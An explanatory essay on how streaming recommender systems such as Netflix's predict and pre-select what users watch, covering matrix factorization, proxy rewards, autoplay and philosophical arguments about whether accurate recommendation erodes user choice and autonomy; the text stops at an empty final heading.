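# Predictive recommendation and the loss of user choice

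## What it means for a service to choose before its user does

A recommender system is software that picks and orders the few items from a large catalogue that a given user will see. Streaming services, video apps, news sites and online shops all use recommender systems. The software predicts what each person will want, mostly from what that person and similar people did before, and shows its picks before the person has asked for anything. Some people find this convenient. Others argue that a service that predicts well enough takes choice away from its users, even though it never refuses them anything. The dispute is hard to follow because "choosing for someone" and "losing agency" can each mean several things.

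### An evening on the couch

When someone turns on Netflix with no particular programme in mind, the service has already arranged the home page. One title, the "billboard", spans the width of the screen, above rows with names such as "New on Netflix" and "Top Picks for You". According to *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025), a study from Netflix and two universities, most users engage with the recommendations in the top-left corner, a block five rows deep and five titles wide. Those 25 titles make up about a third of one per cent of the American catalogue, which the study puts at about 7,000 titles in October 2025.

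On Netflix, a preview starts to play as the viewer moves along a row of titles. Netflix's *How to turn preview autoplay on or off* describes the previews as a way to find the next show and explains how to turn them off. Short labels such as "Emmy Nominee" or "Highly Rewatched" appear beneath the titles. According to Netflix Tudum's *A User Guide to Netflix’s New TV Experience* (2025), giving a finished show a thumbs-up brings up rows of similar titles in real time. Once the viewer has played an episode to the end, the next one begins automatically. By then the viewer has made one selection, from a page that software arranged, and has since needed to act only to stop watching.

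### Five degrees of pre-emption

Pre-emption means selecting or starting something for a user before they have formed or expressed a choice. The degree of pre-emption depends on what happens if the user does nothing and what they must do to get something else.

1. Ordering a catalogue. Every title stays within reach, but some come first. Netflix puts the most strongly recommended titles in the top rows and, for most languages, at the left end of each row. A user who wants something else keeps looking.

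2. Shortening it. The service displays some titles and leaves the rest out of sight. Netflix personalises the choice of rows and the titles in them as well as their order. The vast majority of engagement with recommendations falls within the first ten titles of the first ten rows, as Zielnicki and colleagues report, so a title placed beyond that block is close to absent on an ordinary evening. It has not left the service: Netflix tells members that they can always search the entire catalogue available to them. Search helps most when people already know what to type, though, and even there the order of the results depends partly on a prediction of what the member would enjoy.

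3. Setting a default. An answer stands until the user changes it. A new Netflix member can name a few favourite titles to get the recommendations going; a member who skips that step starts with a diverse and popular set. Automatic play of the next episode is also a standing answer, since Netflix's *Next episode isn't playing automatically* describes it as a profile setting. One such setting governs a great many later evenings.

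4. Starting an item. Autoplay, in the definition of the University of Chicago's *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix’s autoplay*, begins the next episode or film without any input from the user. The practice extends beyond Netflix. On HBO Max a viewer can dismiss the countdown to the next episode in order to see the credits, but according to HBO Max's *How does autoplay work?* this only holds the episode back until the current one has completely finished. Stopping it for good takes a visit to the settings.

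5. Acting without being asked. The software carries out a task that the user does not take part in. A modest example comes from Netflix's *How to use 'Download Next Episode'*: when a viewer finishes a downloaded episode, the app deletes it from the device and fetches the next one. The viewer can switch the feature off, but while it is on nobody puts the question each time.

When a service reorders or shortens a page of options, nothing happens until the user picks one. A default takes effect if the user does nothing, and automatic starting also limits how long the user has to refuse. A silent download happens without giving the user a chance to object.

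A service can pre-empt more of a user's choice while predicting less about the user. It needs to know almost nothing about a person to guess that they will want the fourth episode after finishing the third. Filling 25 places from 7,000 titles so that one of them appeals tonight takes a great deal of knowledge, yet the viewer still makes the final choice. Research on autoplay is therefore evidence about the effect of starting things for people, and much weaker evidence about whether accurate prediction alone harms them.

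### Recommendation, engagement and profiling

When people talk about "the algorithm", they usually mean a recommender system. *Recommender Systems and their Ethical Challenges*, by Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, describes it as a function that takes information about a user's preferences and predicts how the user would rate each item. The European Union's Digital Services Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *General Provisions*, defines it more broadly. The Act includes any fully or partly automated system that an online platform uses to suggest information or determine its "relative order or prominence", so a system that merely orders a page or search results also counts.

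"Finding good items" is too vague a goal for building a recommender system. Milano and colleagues point out that someone has to specify what the options are, what makes a recommendation good and how to measure success. For a shop, a good recommendation may be one that ends in a purchase. For a news site, it may be one that gets a click. Measures of use like these, including plays, hours watched and days active, are called engagement. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) defines engagement more carefully, as behaviours that people show in the ordinary course of using a platform and that are thought to correlate with value to the user, the platform or someone else with a stake.

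The strength of that correlation is disputed. Netflix's *What We Watched the First Half of 2025* (2025) equated engagement with watch time and called it the company's "best indicator of member happiness". Netflix's *What We Watched the First Half of 2026* (2026) said that the company measures the quality of the experience as well as the hours watched. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) describes cases in which engagement does not indicate value, such as when a person replies to a post out of anger, clicks on an item only to find out what it is, or watches an addictive video out of temptation.

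Article 4 of the General Data Protection Regulation defines profiling as the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including to predict their preferences, interests or behaviour. A profile need not contain a name or an age. Netflix's recommendations use viewing history, ratings, the time of day, the device, preferred languages, how long the member watched a title and the activity of members with similar tastes. Netflix states that they do not use demographic information such as age or gender.

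### Three things a person can lose

Critics who say people lose agency to these systems may mean that people have fewer real options, act on desires that are not their own, or feel less in control.

Option freedom means having several real alternatives open, whether or not one would take them. An alternative that nobody can find adds little to that freedom. When Netflix redesigned its television home page in 2025, it moved the shortcuts to search and saved titles to the top of the screen, and conceded in *Unveiling Our Innovative New TV Experience* that they had until then been "somewhat hidden". The change didn't add or remove any titles, but it plausibly made more of the catalogue available in practice.

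Autonomy is governing one's actions by desires and reasons that are one's own. Philosophers disagree about what makes a desire one's own, and *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola, 2023) sorts the main accounts into two groups. On internalist accounts, a person is autonomous when they act from a motive they recognise and endorse. On externalist accounts, a person is autonomous when they respond to the reasons there actually are, which others can judge too. The paper also distinguishes the capacity for autonomy from the right to be treated as someone who has it. A website that tries to trick its visitors violates that right even when experienced visitors see through the trick and keep their capacity.

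Sense of agency is a term from psychology. Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, defines it as the feeling of control over actions and their consequences. People can feel more or less control than they actually have. Most research on it concerns bodily acts, such as flipping a switch and seeing the light come on. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* argues for adding a level at which people feel that the decision itself was theirs. This level is needed for streaming services, because viewers know they pressed play but may be much less sure that they chose the film.

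These losses can occur separately. Suppose every film but one disappears from a service overnight, without notice, and a viewer plays the one that remains, which she had been looking forward to. She has lost only her options, because she still acts for her own reasons and feels as much in control as usual.

Another viewer can choose from the whole catalogue. After months of seeing rows full of dating shows, he has come to crave them. Every night he looks through the alternatives, picks a dating show and feels entirely in control. On reflection, he would rather not have this craving. That wish is a second-order desire, a desire about one's own desires. On an internalist account, it counts against his autonomy even though he has all his options and feels in control.

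A third viewer chose to turn on autoplay so that she could watch while cooking. The next episode to start is the one she wants, and she could stop it with one button, but she still feels carried along. *Does Netflix Chill Our Free Will*, from the University of Chicago, describes research in which a participant expressed a similar feeling, speaking of having to "race to turn it off".

Keeping these losses apart prevents the common mistake of treating evidence for one as evidence for another. Rydenfelt, Lehtiniemi and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy and Algorithms*, saw how easily this happens when they analysed eleven interviews with editors in chief and technologists in Finnish news media. They distinguished freedom of choice, authenticity (acting on desires that are one's own) and responsiveness to reasons; the last two both fall under autonomy as defined above. Their interviewees said personalisation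 enhanced the audience's autonomy in one of these senses and impeded it in another, and sometimes did both within a single sense.

### The two claims and the evidence that could bear on them

Critics claim that a service can confine people by serving them well. If what they were about to want is already on the screen or playing, they have fewer and fewer occasions to look for something else, find out what they want, or change their minds. According to Milano and colleagues, services can confine users by nudging them in a particular direction, trying to "addict" them to some types of content, and limiting the range of options they see.

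Defenders answer that nobody can inspect thousands of titles, so some selection is unavoidable and the only question is how good it is. A viewer who gave each of 7,000 titles ten seconds would need more than nineteen hours. Bonicalzi and colleagues acknowledge that filtering out irrelevant options may help people decide in line with their own goals. Netflix justified its redesign on similar grounds, writing in Tudum's *Netflix's New Layout* that "decision fatigue is real".

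Researchers can in principle measure whether options have shrunk by comparing what a service displays to different users with its full catalogue, and by counting the steps it takes to reach a title that isn't displayed or to switch a feature off. They can also look at how viewing begins. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), an experiment at Netflix, classifies the first play of each session as coming from a recommendation, a manual search, the continuation of something already started or a list of saved titles. Such counts show which routes people take but not which routes were open to them. A small share for search could mean that searching is tedious, or that hardly anyone needed to search.

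Autonomy is harder to measure, because what people do is poor evidence of what they would endorse. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views over-represent quick, emotional reactions over considered ones, so a system that learns from them mostly learns what its users react to. Better evidence would come from experiments that randomly vary what people see and then test whether their wants have changed, or from asking people whether they stand by their habits. A mathematical model can show that a system could change people's tastes under stated assumptions, but not that any system has done so. Even a perfect measurement of changed tastes would leave the philosophical question of which changes undermine autonomy, since friends and teachers change people's tastes too.

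Users' own reports are the natural evidence for their sense of agency. Psychologists also measure it indirectly in the laboratory, for example by how short the interval between an action and its effect seems to the person who acted. In *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (2021), recommendations and autoplay mainly made respondents feel less in control, but irrelevant recommendations also had this effect, because people had to scroll past them. A more accurate system might therefore make users feel more in control while showing them a narrower range of things.

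Some of the most concrete findings don't fit neatly under any of the three meanings. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) reports that 76 American Netflix users watched less when autoplay was off, so autoplay does change what people do. But the drop in viewing alone doesn't show which viewers had been glad of the extra episode and which had regretted it.

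## How streaming services predict and select: the companies' own documents

Netflix's engineers have written about their recommender system for more than a decade, most recently in two technical papers from the summer of 2026. The engineers explain how software fills the small part of the home page that most members look at, and what Netflix trains the software to achieve.

### The case for a short menu

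Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015) wrote in *The Netflix Recommender System* that a typical member loses interest after perhaps 60 to 90 seconds of choosing, having looked at 10 to 20 titles on one or two screens. They added that if the member has found nothing appealing by then, the risk of them abandoning the service rises substantially. Netflix therefore designed the recommender to put something compelling on those screens.

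Both authors worked at Netflix. They credited the figure to consumer research but cited no study, so outsiders cannot tell whom the researchers observed or how. The figure is good evidence of how Netflix reasoned in 2015, but weak evidence of how long people browse now.

They also wrote that customers ask for as much choice as possible, with thorough search and navigation tools, but that what "actually works" is "a few compelling choices simply presented". They judged what works by testing how much members watched and how many cancelled. Netflix had set aside what members said they wanted because of how they behaved. That may have been right, since people can misjudge what will please them. But viewing hours and cancellations cannot show whether members would have agreed to be shown fewer choices than they asked for.

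### From recorded behaviour to a page of rows

When Netflix sent out DVDs by post, a star rating was the main sign that a member had watched a film. By 2015, its streaming service recorded what each member watched, when and on which device, as well as where in the product they had found the title and which recommendations they had seen but not played.

The philosophy article *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2025) borrows a four-stage description of how social media platforms turn such records into a feed. The platform first removes or flags items that break its rules. It then narrows what may be millions of items to about 500 candidates that could plausibly interest the user. A ranking model scores each candidate on how engaging the user is likely to find it. Finally, the platform re-ranks the items as a group and might, for example, break up a run of posts by one person.

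Netflix chooses what enters its catalogue, which is small enough for a model to score every title. Arranging the home page is harder because Netflix has to choose rows as well as titles. In 2015 a home page had about 40 rows with up to 75 videos in each, and different algorithms filled different rows. The "Continue Watching" algorithm estimated whether a member meant to resume a title or had given up on it, based on how long ago they last watched it, where they stopped and whether they had watched other things since.

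A typical member had tens of thousands of possible rows. Until 2015 a fixed template determined which type of row went where. An algorithm then replaced it and optimised the page for diversity as well as relevance, because people's moods vary and households share accounts. Other software chose the picture for each title and the facts beside it, so members could see different reasons to watch the same film. One might learn that it had won an Oscar, and another that it resembled something they had just watched.

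Position also affects how far people browse. *GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "stopping power" for how strongly a row or title captures attention and ends browsing. When "Continue Watching" is near the top, members tend to resume something they have started instead of exploring. Rows with larger artwork also tend to reduce scrolling. Moving one row can therefore change how many other options a viewer sees, even if every title stays on the page.

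### Matrix factorization, with two users and three films

Netflix's early recommendations were based on predicting how many stars a member would give a film. In 2006 the company offered $1 million to the first team that could improve its recommendations by 10 per cent. A group of computer scientists won in 2009 by adapting a method called matrix factorization, according to Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?*

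The method gives every user and every film a short list of numbers. Each position in the list stands for a hidden trait. A film's number is how much of the trait it has, and a user's number is how much the user likes that trait. To predict a rating, the software multiplies the two lists position by position and adds the results. This invented example has two traits.

| | Heist film (2, 0) | Romance (0, 2) | Spy film (2, 0.5) |
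|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (2, 1) | 4 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Ben (1, 2) | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Ana and Ben have rated the heist film and the romance, and the numbers reproduce those four ratings exactly. Neither has seen the spy film, whose numbers come from other people's ratings. The software recommends it to Ana because her predicted rating is 2 × 2 + 1 × 0.5 = 4.5, while Ben's is only 3.

The software starts with arbitrary numbers for the traits and adjusts them until its predictions come close to the known ratings, so nobody has to tell it what the traits are. Suppose Ana watches the spy film and gives it 3.5, one star less than predicted. In a common form of training, the software multiplies the error by a small step size, here 0.1, then multiplies each list by the result and subtracts it from the other list. Ana's becomes (2, 1) − 0.1 × (2, 0.5) = (1.8, 0.95). The film's becomes (2, 0.5) − 0.1 × (2, 1)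 = (1.8, 0.4). The new prediction for Ana is 1.8 × 1.8 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 3.62, much closer to her rating.

The predicted rating for Ben of the spy film has also fallen, from 3 to 2.6, although Ben has done nothing. The method draws on the behaviour of similar people in this way, so the software can predict Ana's ratings well without representing her reasons. A trait may happen to resemble a genre, but it need not match any reason Ana would give a friend for liking a film.

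### From ratings to sequences, and from sequences to whole pages

In this basic form, matrix factorization ignores the order of events, so it treats someone who finished a thriller an hour ago the same as someone who finished it last year. Sequence models process a member's actions in order and predict what comes next, much as a language model predicts the next word.

By 2025 Netflix had built a foundation model (a large model trained once and reused for many purposes) on this principle. In the talk *One model to rule recommendations*, Feng (2025) explained that separate models for different rows and pages had each been processing the same viewing histories from scratch. For each event, the shared model takes in the time, the place (country, device, page and row), the member's action, the title and the duration. It can predict the next title, as well as the type of action, its duration, the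 device and the time of the next play. Netflix's engineers also trained it to predict several events ahead so that it would focus less on the very next one.

Estimating when someone will next press play means predicting a decision they have not yet faced. But Feng gave no figures for how accurate such estimates are, and each product that uses the model needs only some of the estimates.

GenPage, which Wang and colleagues described in June 2026, uses a single model to write out the home page from left to right and top to bottom. It works in five steps.

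1. Software turns the member's history into tokens, the units that the model reads. "Watched *Orange Is the New Black* for 50 minutes, 30 days ago" takes four: the title, the type of action, how long ago it happened and how long it lasted.

2. The model trains on past pages that members responded to well, and learns to produce similar ones.

3. A reward system scores each title that members saw on those pages. A series that someone binged in one night earns more than a film they watched for ten minutes, and a title they abandoned earns a negative score. Further training teaches the model to estimate these values.

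4. For a new visit, the model estimates the value of every permitted row or title, adds the highest to the page and repeats. To save time it picks only the first few titles of each row in this way, then fills the rest of the row at once.

5. At each position, business rules block some candidates. If Netflix wants a row of popular games in second place, the software rules out every other row there.

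Netflix often generates the page a few rows at a time and feeds the member's latest actions back into the model, so the lower rows may not exist yet when the member starts to scroll. In a live test, recent actions quickly changed the recommendations, and the effect faded after a day or two. The test version raised Netflix's main engagement measure by 0.24 per cent, though it still picked from candidates that the older system supplied. A version that learns to optimise the page as a whole had not yet reached members.

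Netflix has also tried using a language model to rank titles. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix retrained an open-source language model on its own data and supplied each member's history as text. Off-the-shelf language models recommended globally popular titles too often and made up titles that Netflix does not carry. The retrained model can score only titles in the catalogue, and it scores them all in one pass.

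The text describing a member's history has to be short, because every extra word costs money to process. The engineers keep long plays and thumbs-up ratings in detail, compress binges, and leave out very short plays and stray clicks. They summarise much older viewing briefly or omit it. In a four-week test on about a tenth of Netflix's traffic, the new ranker raised the main online measure by 0.006 per cent, so it barely changed what members did. It needed far fewer hand-built inputs than the old ranker, which was a considerable gain for engineers.

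### How weights turn predictions into an order

Predictions alone do not put a page in order. If one clip will probably earn a like and another will probably start an argument in the comments, someone has to decide how much a like and a comment are worth. Brown reproduces a simplified formula for social media from Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, in which P means "the probability of":

Value = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × expected viewing time − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

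Take two clips with invented predictions, and ignore the three penalties for now.

| | Baking lesson | Staged quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Probability of a comment | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Probability of a share | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Expected viewing time, in minutes | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Value if a share counts 10 | 2.36 | 2.85 |
| Value if a share counts 2 | 2.28 | 2.05 |

With the original weights, the lesson scores 0.20 + 0.06 + 0.10 + 2.00 = 2.36 and the quarrel scores 0.05 + 0.60 + 1.00 + 1.20 = 2.85, so the quarrel goes first. If the company lowers the weight on shares from 10 to 2, the lesson goes first, although the user's tastes and the predictions about them have not changed. The penalties can also reverse the order, since a 10 per cent chance that the quarrel is clickbait takes one point off its score. If viewing time were measured in seconds instead of minutes,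 the same weight of 4 would make it outweigh everything else.

Netflix also has to decide how much weight to give each signal, although its home page has no comments or shares to count. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* lists reweighting plays, play duration and thumbs ratings among the routine changes Netflix made in early 2025. Li and colleagues also use weights to balance films, series, games, live events and podcasts in line with business objectives. The order on the screen therefore reflects what Netflix wants to promote as well as what it expects the member to like. Netflix's papers don't give the weights, so a member cannot work out how much each consideration affects a title's position.

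### Retention and its stand-ins

Netflix describes its goal as long-term member satisfaction, which it judges mainly by retention, meaning whether people keep their subscriptions. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt defended this by arguing that, because all of Netflix's revenue came from monthly fees and members could easily cancel at any time, product changes that raised revenue were "fairly equivalent" to changes that gave members more value.

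The argument has weakened since 2015 because Netflix now also sells advertising. An extra hour of viewing with adverts can earn the company money whether or not the viewer is glad of it. Even without advertising, the argument holds only if people cancel when a service stops being good for them. Someone may keep paying because the rest of the household watches, or because of a habit they would like to break.

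Retention is also a poor signal for training a recommender. If half the members in a test stay subscribed, Netflix needs about two million people in each group to detect a difference of 0.1 percentage points in retention. A renewal comes after many evenings of viewing, and it is hard to tell which recommendation led to it. In *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024) explain that the company instead trains on a "proxy reward", a score it calculates from responses such as playing a title, finishing it and giving it a thumbs-up.

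Some of those responses arrive late or never. A member may take weeks to finish a series, and many people never give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Netflix uses a second model to predict the missing responses from what the member has done so far, then trains the recommender on these predictions along with the real responses. A recommendation can therefore be credited with approval that the member never expressed.

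A proxy can also diverge from the goal. Pan and colleagues warn that pushing too hard for clicks can promote clickbait. They report that models that scored better on the proxy often failed to improve, or even worsened, the live measures Netflix uses for satisfaction. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2026) explains that the full result may take several weeks to arrive, while quicker signals reflect the long-term goal "only imperfectly".

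*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that a change rarely has opposite effects in the short and long run. The exceptions they named included changes to signals of content quality. Facebook weakened its quality controls, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active than other users by most measures, but after two years it was less active. YouTube marked down videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was 0.5 per cent lower after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group.

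These cases support the defenders' view that a company planning for the long term has reasons not to recommend junk. But the workshop was about long-term business outcomes, and in both cases the eventual benefit was more use. *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, from Google, similarly substitutes use for user experience, looking for early behaviour that predicts whether people will visit the platform more often over five months. Under this measure, someone who visits every night and wishes they didn't would count as a success.

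Li and colleagues recognise part of the problem, cautioning that a model trained on raw viewing could favour bingeing over discovery. They give extra weight to actions that tend to go with returning or with exploring more of the catalogue. This may well widen what members see, but it still uses behaviour as a proxy for what members would endorse. A thumbs-up comes closer to a considered judgement, but it applies to one title, not to the whole evening or the habit of spending evenings that way.

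### Selecting before anyone asks

Notifications can reach people who haven't opened the app, unlike a home page. *Thinking Fast & Slow for a Personalized Notification System*, thenote.app's third-party summary of a Netflix post, reports that Netflix sends hundreds of millions of messages a day. According to the summary, Netflix's difficulty is that too many messages tire people and make them opt out, while too few leave them unaware of things they might enjoy.

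Netflix's newer uses of generative AI differ in how much say they give the viewer. *How Netflix is using AI to personalize streaming* (Lazzaro, 2026) reports a pilot in which members talk with the service about what they want to watch. Ritwik Kumar, the company's vice president of AI strategy and innovation, said that people turned out to have more to say about their mood than a search box had let them express. If so, the feature gives members more of a chance to form and state a wish before the software selects anything. In contrast, Netflix's new advertising format shows viewers something they did not ask for. When a viewer pauses *Stranger Things*, an advert that refers to elements of the show can appear.

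Spotify's DJ, a feature from 2023, automates a whole listening session. The listener starts it with one tap, and the software picks the songs and introduces them in a synthetic voice. The listener can ask for a change of mood but never has to choose a track. ChatGPT Pulse, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, does research overnight, before the user asks for it. It infers the subjects from past chats and other information the user has shared, and has the results ready in the morning.

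Sun (2026), in *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents*, sees a limit to this trend. People can let an assistant buy a laptop because they value the laptop, not the shopping, but no assistant can watch a film for pleasure on their behalf. Sun allows that an assistant may filter and schedule what a person watches. But critics of recommendation worry about this filtering and scheduling, which can leave a person watching films without choosing any of them.

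Amazon's US patent on "anticipatory package shipping", granted in December 2013, looks like the extreme case of acting on predictions about physical goods. It describes sending a parcel towards an area where the company expects an order and completing the address on the way. If nobody orders the item and returning it would cost too much, Amazon might discount it or give it away. Companies patent many ideas they never use, and Amazon has not publicly confirmed that it ever shipped parcels this way. In its main form, the scheme would also leave customers more choice than autoplay does, because they would still have to place an order.

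### What Netflix's own measurements can detect

Papers by Netflix engineers are strong evidence of how the company builds its recommender and what it rewards, but much weaker evidence of how the system affects people, partly because Netflix employees choose the measures and sometimes do not name them. For example, the 0.24 per cent gain from GenPage was in a "core user engagement metric" that the paper does not define.

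Netflix tests many new algorithms on past viewing before it tries them on members. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt acknowledged that these tests rely on the assumption that people would have played the same titles if they had seen a different page. Past choices depend partly on past pages, so even openness about the records would not reveal what members would have picked from a page that nobody had arranged for them.

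Live tests avoid that assumption, but they detect only what Netflix records. GenPage unexpectedly changed the mix of new and established titles that members saw, and the mix of series and films. Wang and colleagues suspect that more precise personalisation caused this and plan to investigate. They noticed the change because Netflix logs every title it displays, but it has no similar log of what members would otherwise have wanted or whether they felt the choice was theirs.

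## The argument that perfect service becomes confinement

Critics fear that recommendations could become so good that people stop looking past them, and that this could confine people about as well as a rule against leaving. By Netflix's measures, a member who watches what the home page offers, enjoys it and comes back the next evening is a success. Critics think that this member may still be losing something, and that neither the member nor the company would notice.

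### The argument in five steps

Several writers have argued for parts of this view. Put together, the parts make one argument:

1. The service offers the user what they would have chosen anyway.
2. The better it does this, the less reason the user has to look elsewhere.
3. Alternatives that the user never meets stop being live options, meaning options they might actually take.
4. The service learns about the user only from how they respond to what it offered.
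5. So the user stays within a range that nobody has forbidden them to leave.

Suppose someone has spent a year watching crime dramas, which now fill most of her home page. She likes them, so she rarely scrolls far or searches. She might have loved films about mountaineering, and she is free to search for them, but she has never come across one on the service. Nothing in her viewing record suggests this interest, so the service keeps showing her mostly crime dramas.

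A popular version of the worry comes from a *Wired* advice column, which Raicu discusses in *On Recommendation Algorithms and What Makes Us Boring*. A reader told the columnist, Meghan O'Gieblyn, that a music app was "scarily good" at predicting songs, and asked whether that made them boring. O'Gieblyn suspected that the reader was really afraid of not being free. She also described people who scroll quickly past an unfamiliar video, or hesitate before playing an unusual film, in case the software treats their curiosity as a lasting interest. Raicu thinks such people are boring because they comply with the software, not because it can predict them. Their caution also distorts the record of their interests, which omits the curiosity they held back.

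LSE's review of *Re-Engineering Humanity*, by Brett Frischmann and Evan Selinger, describes a cycle in which companies analyse data about people to shape what they see, and people's reactions become more data. Milano and colleagues add that the user profile at the centre of this cycle shifts when other users behave differently, and that its categories may not match anything the user would recognise in themselves. They conclude that the system does not simply record who the user already is but helps to construct their identity as it goes along.

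### Recommenders as traps

In *Captivating algorithms*, the anthropologist Seaver (2018) asks how people who build recommenders came to describe their work as catching users. Between 2011 and 2016, he did fieldwork among developers of music recommenders in the United States to find out what they thought the systems were for and how they decided whether the systems worked. They most often told him that a recommender should keep people on the platform.

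One of Seaver's informants, whom he calls Mike, was chief scientist at a personalised radio company he calls Willow. A listener typed in an artist's name, and Willow played an endless stream of similar music, adjusting it to skips and ratings. The software could distinguish listeners who wanted to stay close to their original request from those who liked to explore. New listeners had not yet supplied the data this required, so Willow played them hits. "I'm just trying to get you hooked," Mike explained. He also described his job as making sure the music was "awesome", and Seaver saw no sign that Mike felt the two aims conflicted.

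Developers had not always talked this way. In the mid-1990s, researchers built recommenders to help people cope with growing catalogues. They came to judge these systems by root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. If predictions for three films are off by 1, 1 and 0 stars, the error is about 0.82. Improvements became hard to find, and surveys suggested that beyond a certain point a smaller error did not make users more satisfied. According to Seaver, Netflix never used the algorithm that won its million-dollar prize, partly because it was unwieldy and partly because the company had moved from posting discs to streaming.

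With streaming, developers came to trust logs of behaviour more than users' own ratings, and to treat continued use as a sign of satisfaction. Seaver calls the engagement measures that followed "captivation metrics". One is "dwell time", the length of a visit.

Seaver then takes the talk of hooking literally and compares recommenders with animal traps. Otis Mason, a museum curator who surveyed Native American traps in 1900, defined a trap as an invention for "inducing animals to commit incarceration, self-arrest, or suicide". The animal has to play its part, so the hunter must know what it eats and likes and build that knowledge into the device. Seaver also borrows the anthropologist Alfred Gell's idea that a trap works like a drama, in which the catch is only the last scene. Captivation metrics fit this picture better than error scores do, since they track a relationship over time and draw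 on actions that users may not know are being recorded.

The comparison to traps gives critics an answer to the objection that users act voluntarily. BJ Fogg, who founded Stanford's Persuasive Technology Lab in 1998, defines persuasion as non-coercive. Seaver thinks this definition has shielded designers from ethical criticism, because it implies that users chose to go along with whatever a product does to them. But an animal also walks into a trap without being forced. If traps work in the middle ground between force and persuasion, showing that nobody forced the user settles little.

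A home page, however, never shuts as a mousetrap does, so Seaver describes a slower kind of trap. Personalisation has spread from a few rows to nearly everything a service displays, and from a few services to much of online culture. It has become infrastructure, which he calls "a trap in slow motion". He compares it to the way hunters in the Kalahari plant bushes to drive animals towards snares, so that an animal is in effect caught before it touches anything. People caught this slowly can still live and act, and the infrastructure enables some of their activity while constraining it.

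Seaver's comparison of recommenders to traps supports less than critics might want. He does not believe that anyone could live free of all such enclosures, and he recommends turning the traps to new ends instead of trying to escape them. If every infrastructure is a trap, calling a recommender one does not show that it wrongs anybody. His fieldwork is good evidence that some developers set out to keep users and said so, but it cannot show how many users they kept or whether those users heard a narrower range of music as a result.

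### Predicting a choice and making it

Predicting a choice does not force it. A waiter who guesses that a regular customer will order the soup has not made her order it. If he brings it before she opens the menu, she can still send it back, but she now gets soup if she does nothing. Recommender systems similarly change the default when they act on a prediction, and the size of the change depends on how much they do before the user chooses.

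Shoshana Zuboff goes further in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), arguing that companies that profit from predicting behaviour discovered that the surest way to predict it is to steer it. If she is right, a recommender may be accurate because it led users to choose what it was going to offer, rather than because it found what they would have chosen anyway. Zuboff wrote mainly about companies that sell predictions to advertisers. A subscription service has less obvious reason to steer its users, though Netflix now sells advertising too. Whatever the service's motive, accuracy measured on a page it arranged does not show whether it predicted users' choices or influenced them.

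There may also be no fact about what the user would have chosen. Seaver reports experiments in which people often gave the same item different ratings at different times, and a graduate student told him that preferences were simply "noisy". No system can predict a preference more precisely than the person holds it. On many evenings a viewer would probably be content with any of dozens of films, and the service's selection determines which one she watches. The argument would therefore be more accurate if it started from the claim that the service offers something the user is glad to accept. On that account the service has more influence, because it decides among the films she would have accepted.

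Another difficulty with the argument is that a perfect service would recommend something else on an evening when a viewer was tired of crime dramas, and would recommend a film about mountaineering if she would enjoy one. The argument therefore applies mainly to a service that predicts tonight's choice very well but predicts much less well what someone would come to like after looking around. People form some wants only after they encounter the things they come to want, so a service can satisfy every want its user has now and still remove opportunities to form new ones.

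### Contentment and the motive to look

In *Of Power*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke offers a psychological reason why good recommendations might stop people looking for something better. He argued that people change what they are doing only when they feel some "uneasiness", and that believing something better exists is not enough. A man who is content with being poor may accept that wealth has advantages over poverty and still do nothing about it.

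A viewer may likewise accept that the catalogue probably holds something better than the titles on her screen. But if those titles are good enough, she is not dissatisfied and does not search. Each well-chosen row removes a small dissatisfaction that might have led her to search. Curious people explore even when nothing is bothering them, unless curiosity is itself a kind of uneasiness. Good service will therefore probably affect some users' searching much more than others'.

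But having no reason to look is not obviously a loss. In *Choosing Not to Choose*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2014) notes that people often want to leave a decision to someone else, and argues that an institution that makes them choose anyway may itself be paternalistic. On this view, a listener who asks Spotify's DJ to pick the evening's music has exercised her freedom, much as a diner does by asking the chef to decide.

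Sunstein argues that whether it is better to choose or to delegate depends largely on how much effort the decision takes and how much harm a mistake does. Suppose a viewer takes ten minutes to choose a film and always chooses well. The service chooses at once, but one time in five it picks a film she abandons after twenty minutes. Delegating therefore takes an average of four minutes of her evening, while choosing takes ten. By this measure, she should choose for herself only if more than half of the service's picks fail.

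Sunstein himself considers it important that people learn by choosing and develop their own preferences and values, which the sum leaves out. The viewer saves six minutes an evening but never discovers mountaineering films. According to Reading the Markets (2015), a blog that reviewed his work, Sunstein considers personalized defaults good on balance but admits that they could narrow people's horizons. He also reports that most people rejected "predictive shopping", in which a seller works out from past choices what someone will want to buy, and preferred to choose actively. People may mind prediction less with films, since an unwanted film costs them less than an unwanted purchase.

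His defence also requires that the person decided to delegate. Someone who taps the DJ button has decided, but someone whose profile came with automatic play switched on may never have considered the matter. Even a deliberate decision gives his defence less support if it is hard to reverse.

### Alternatives that nobody meets

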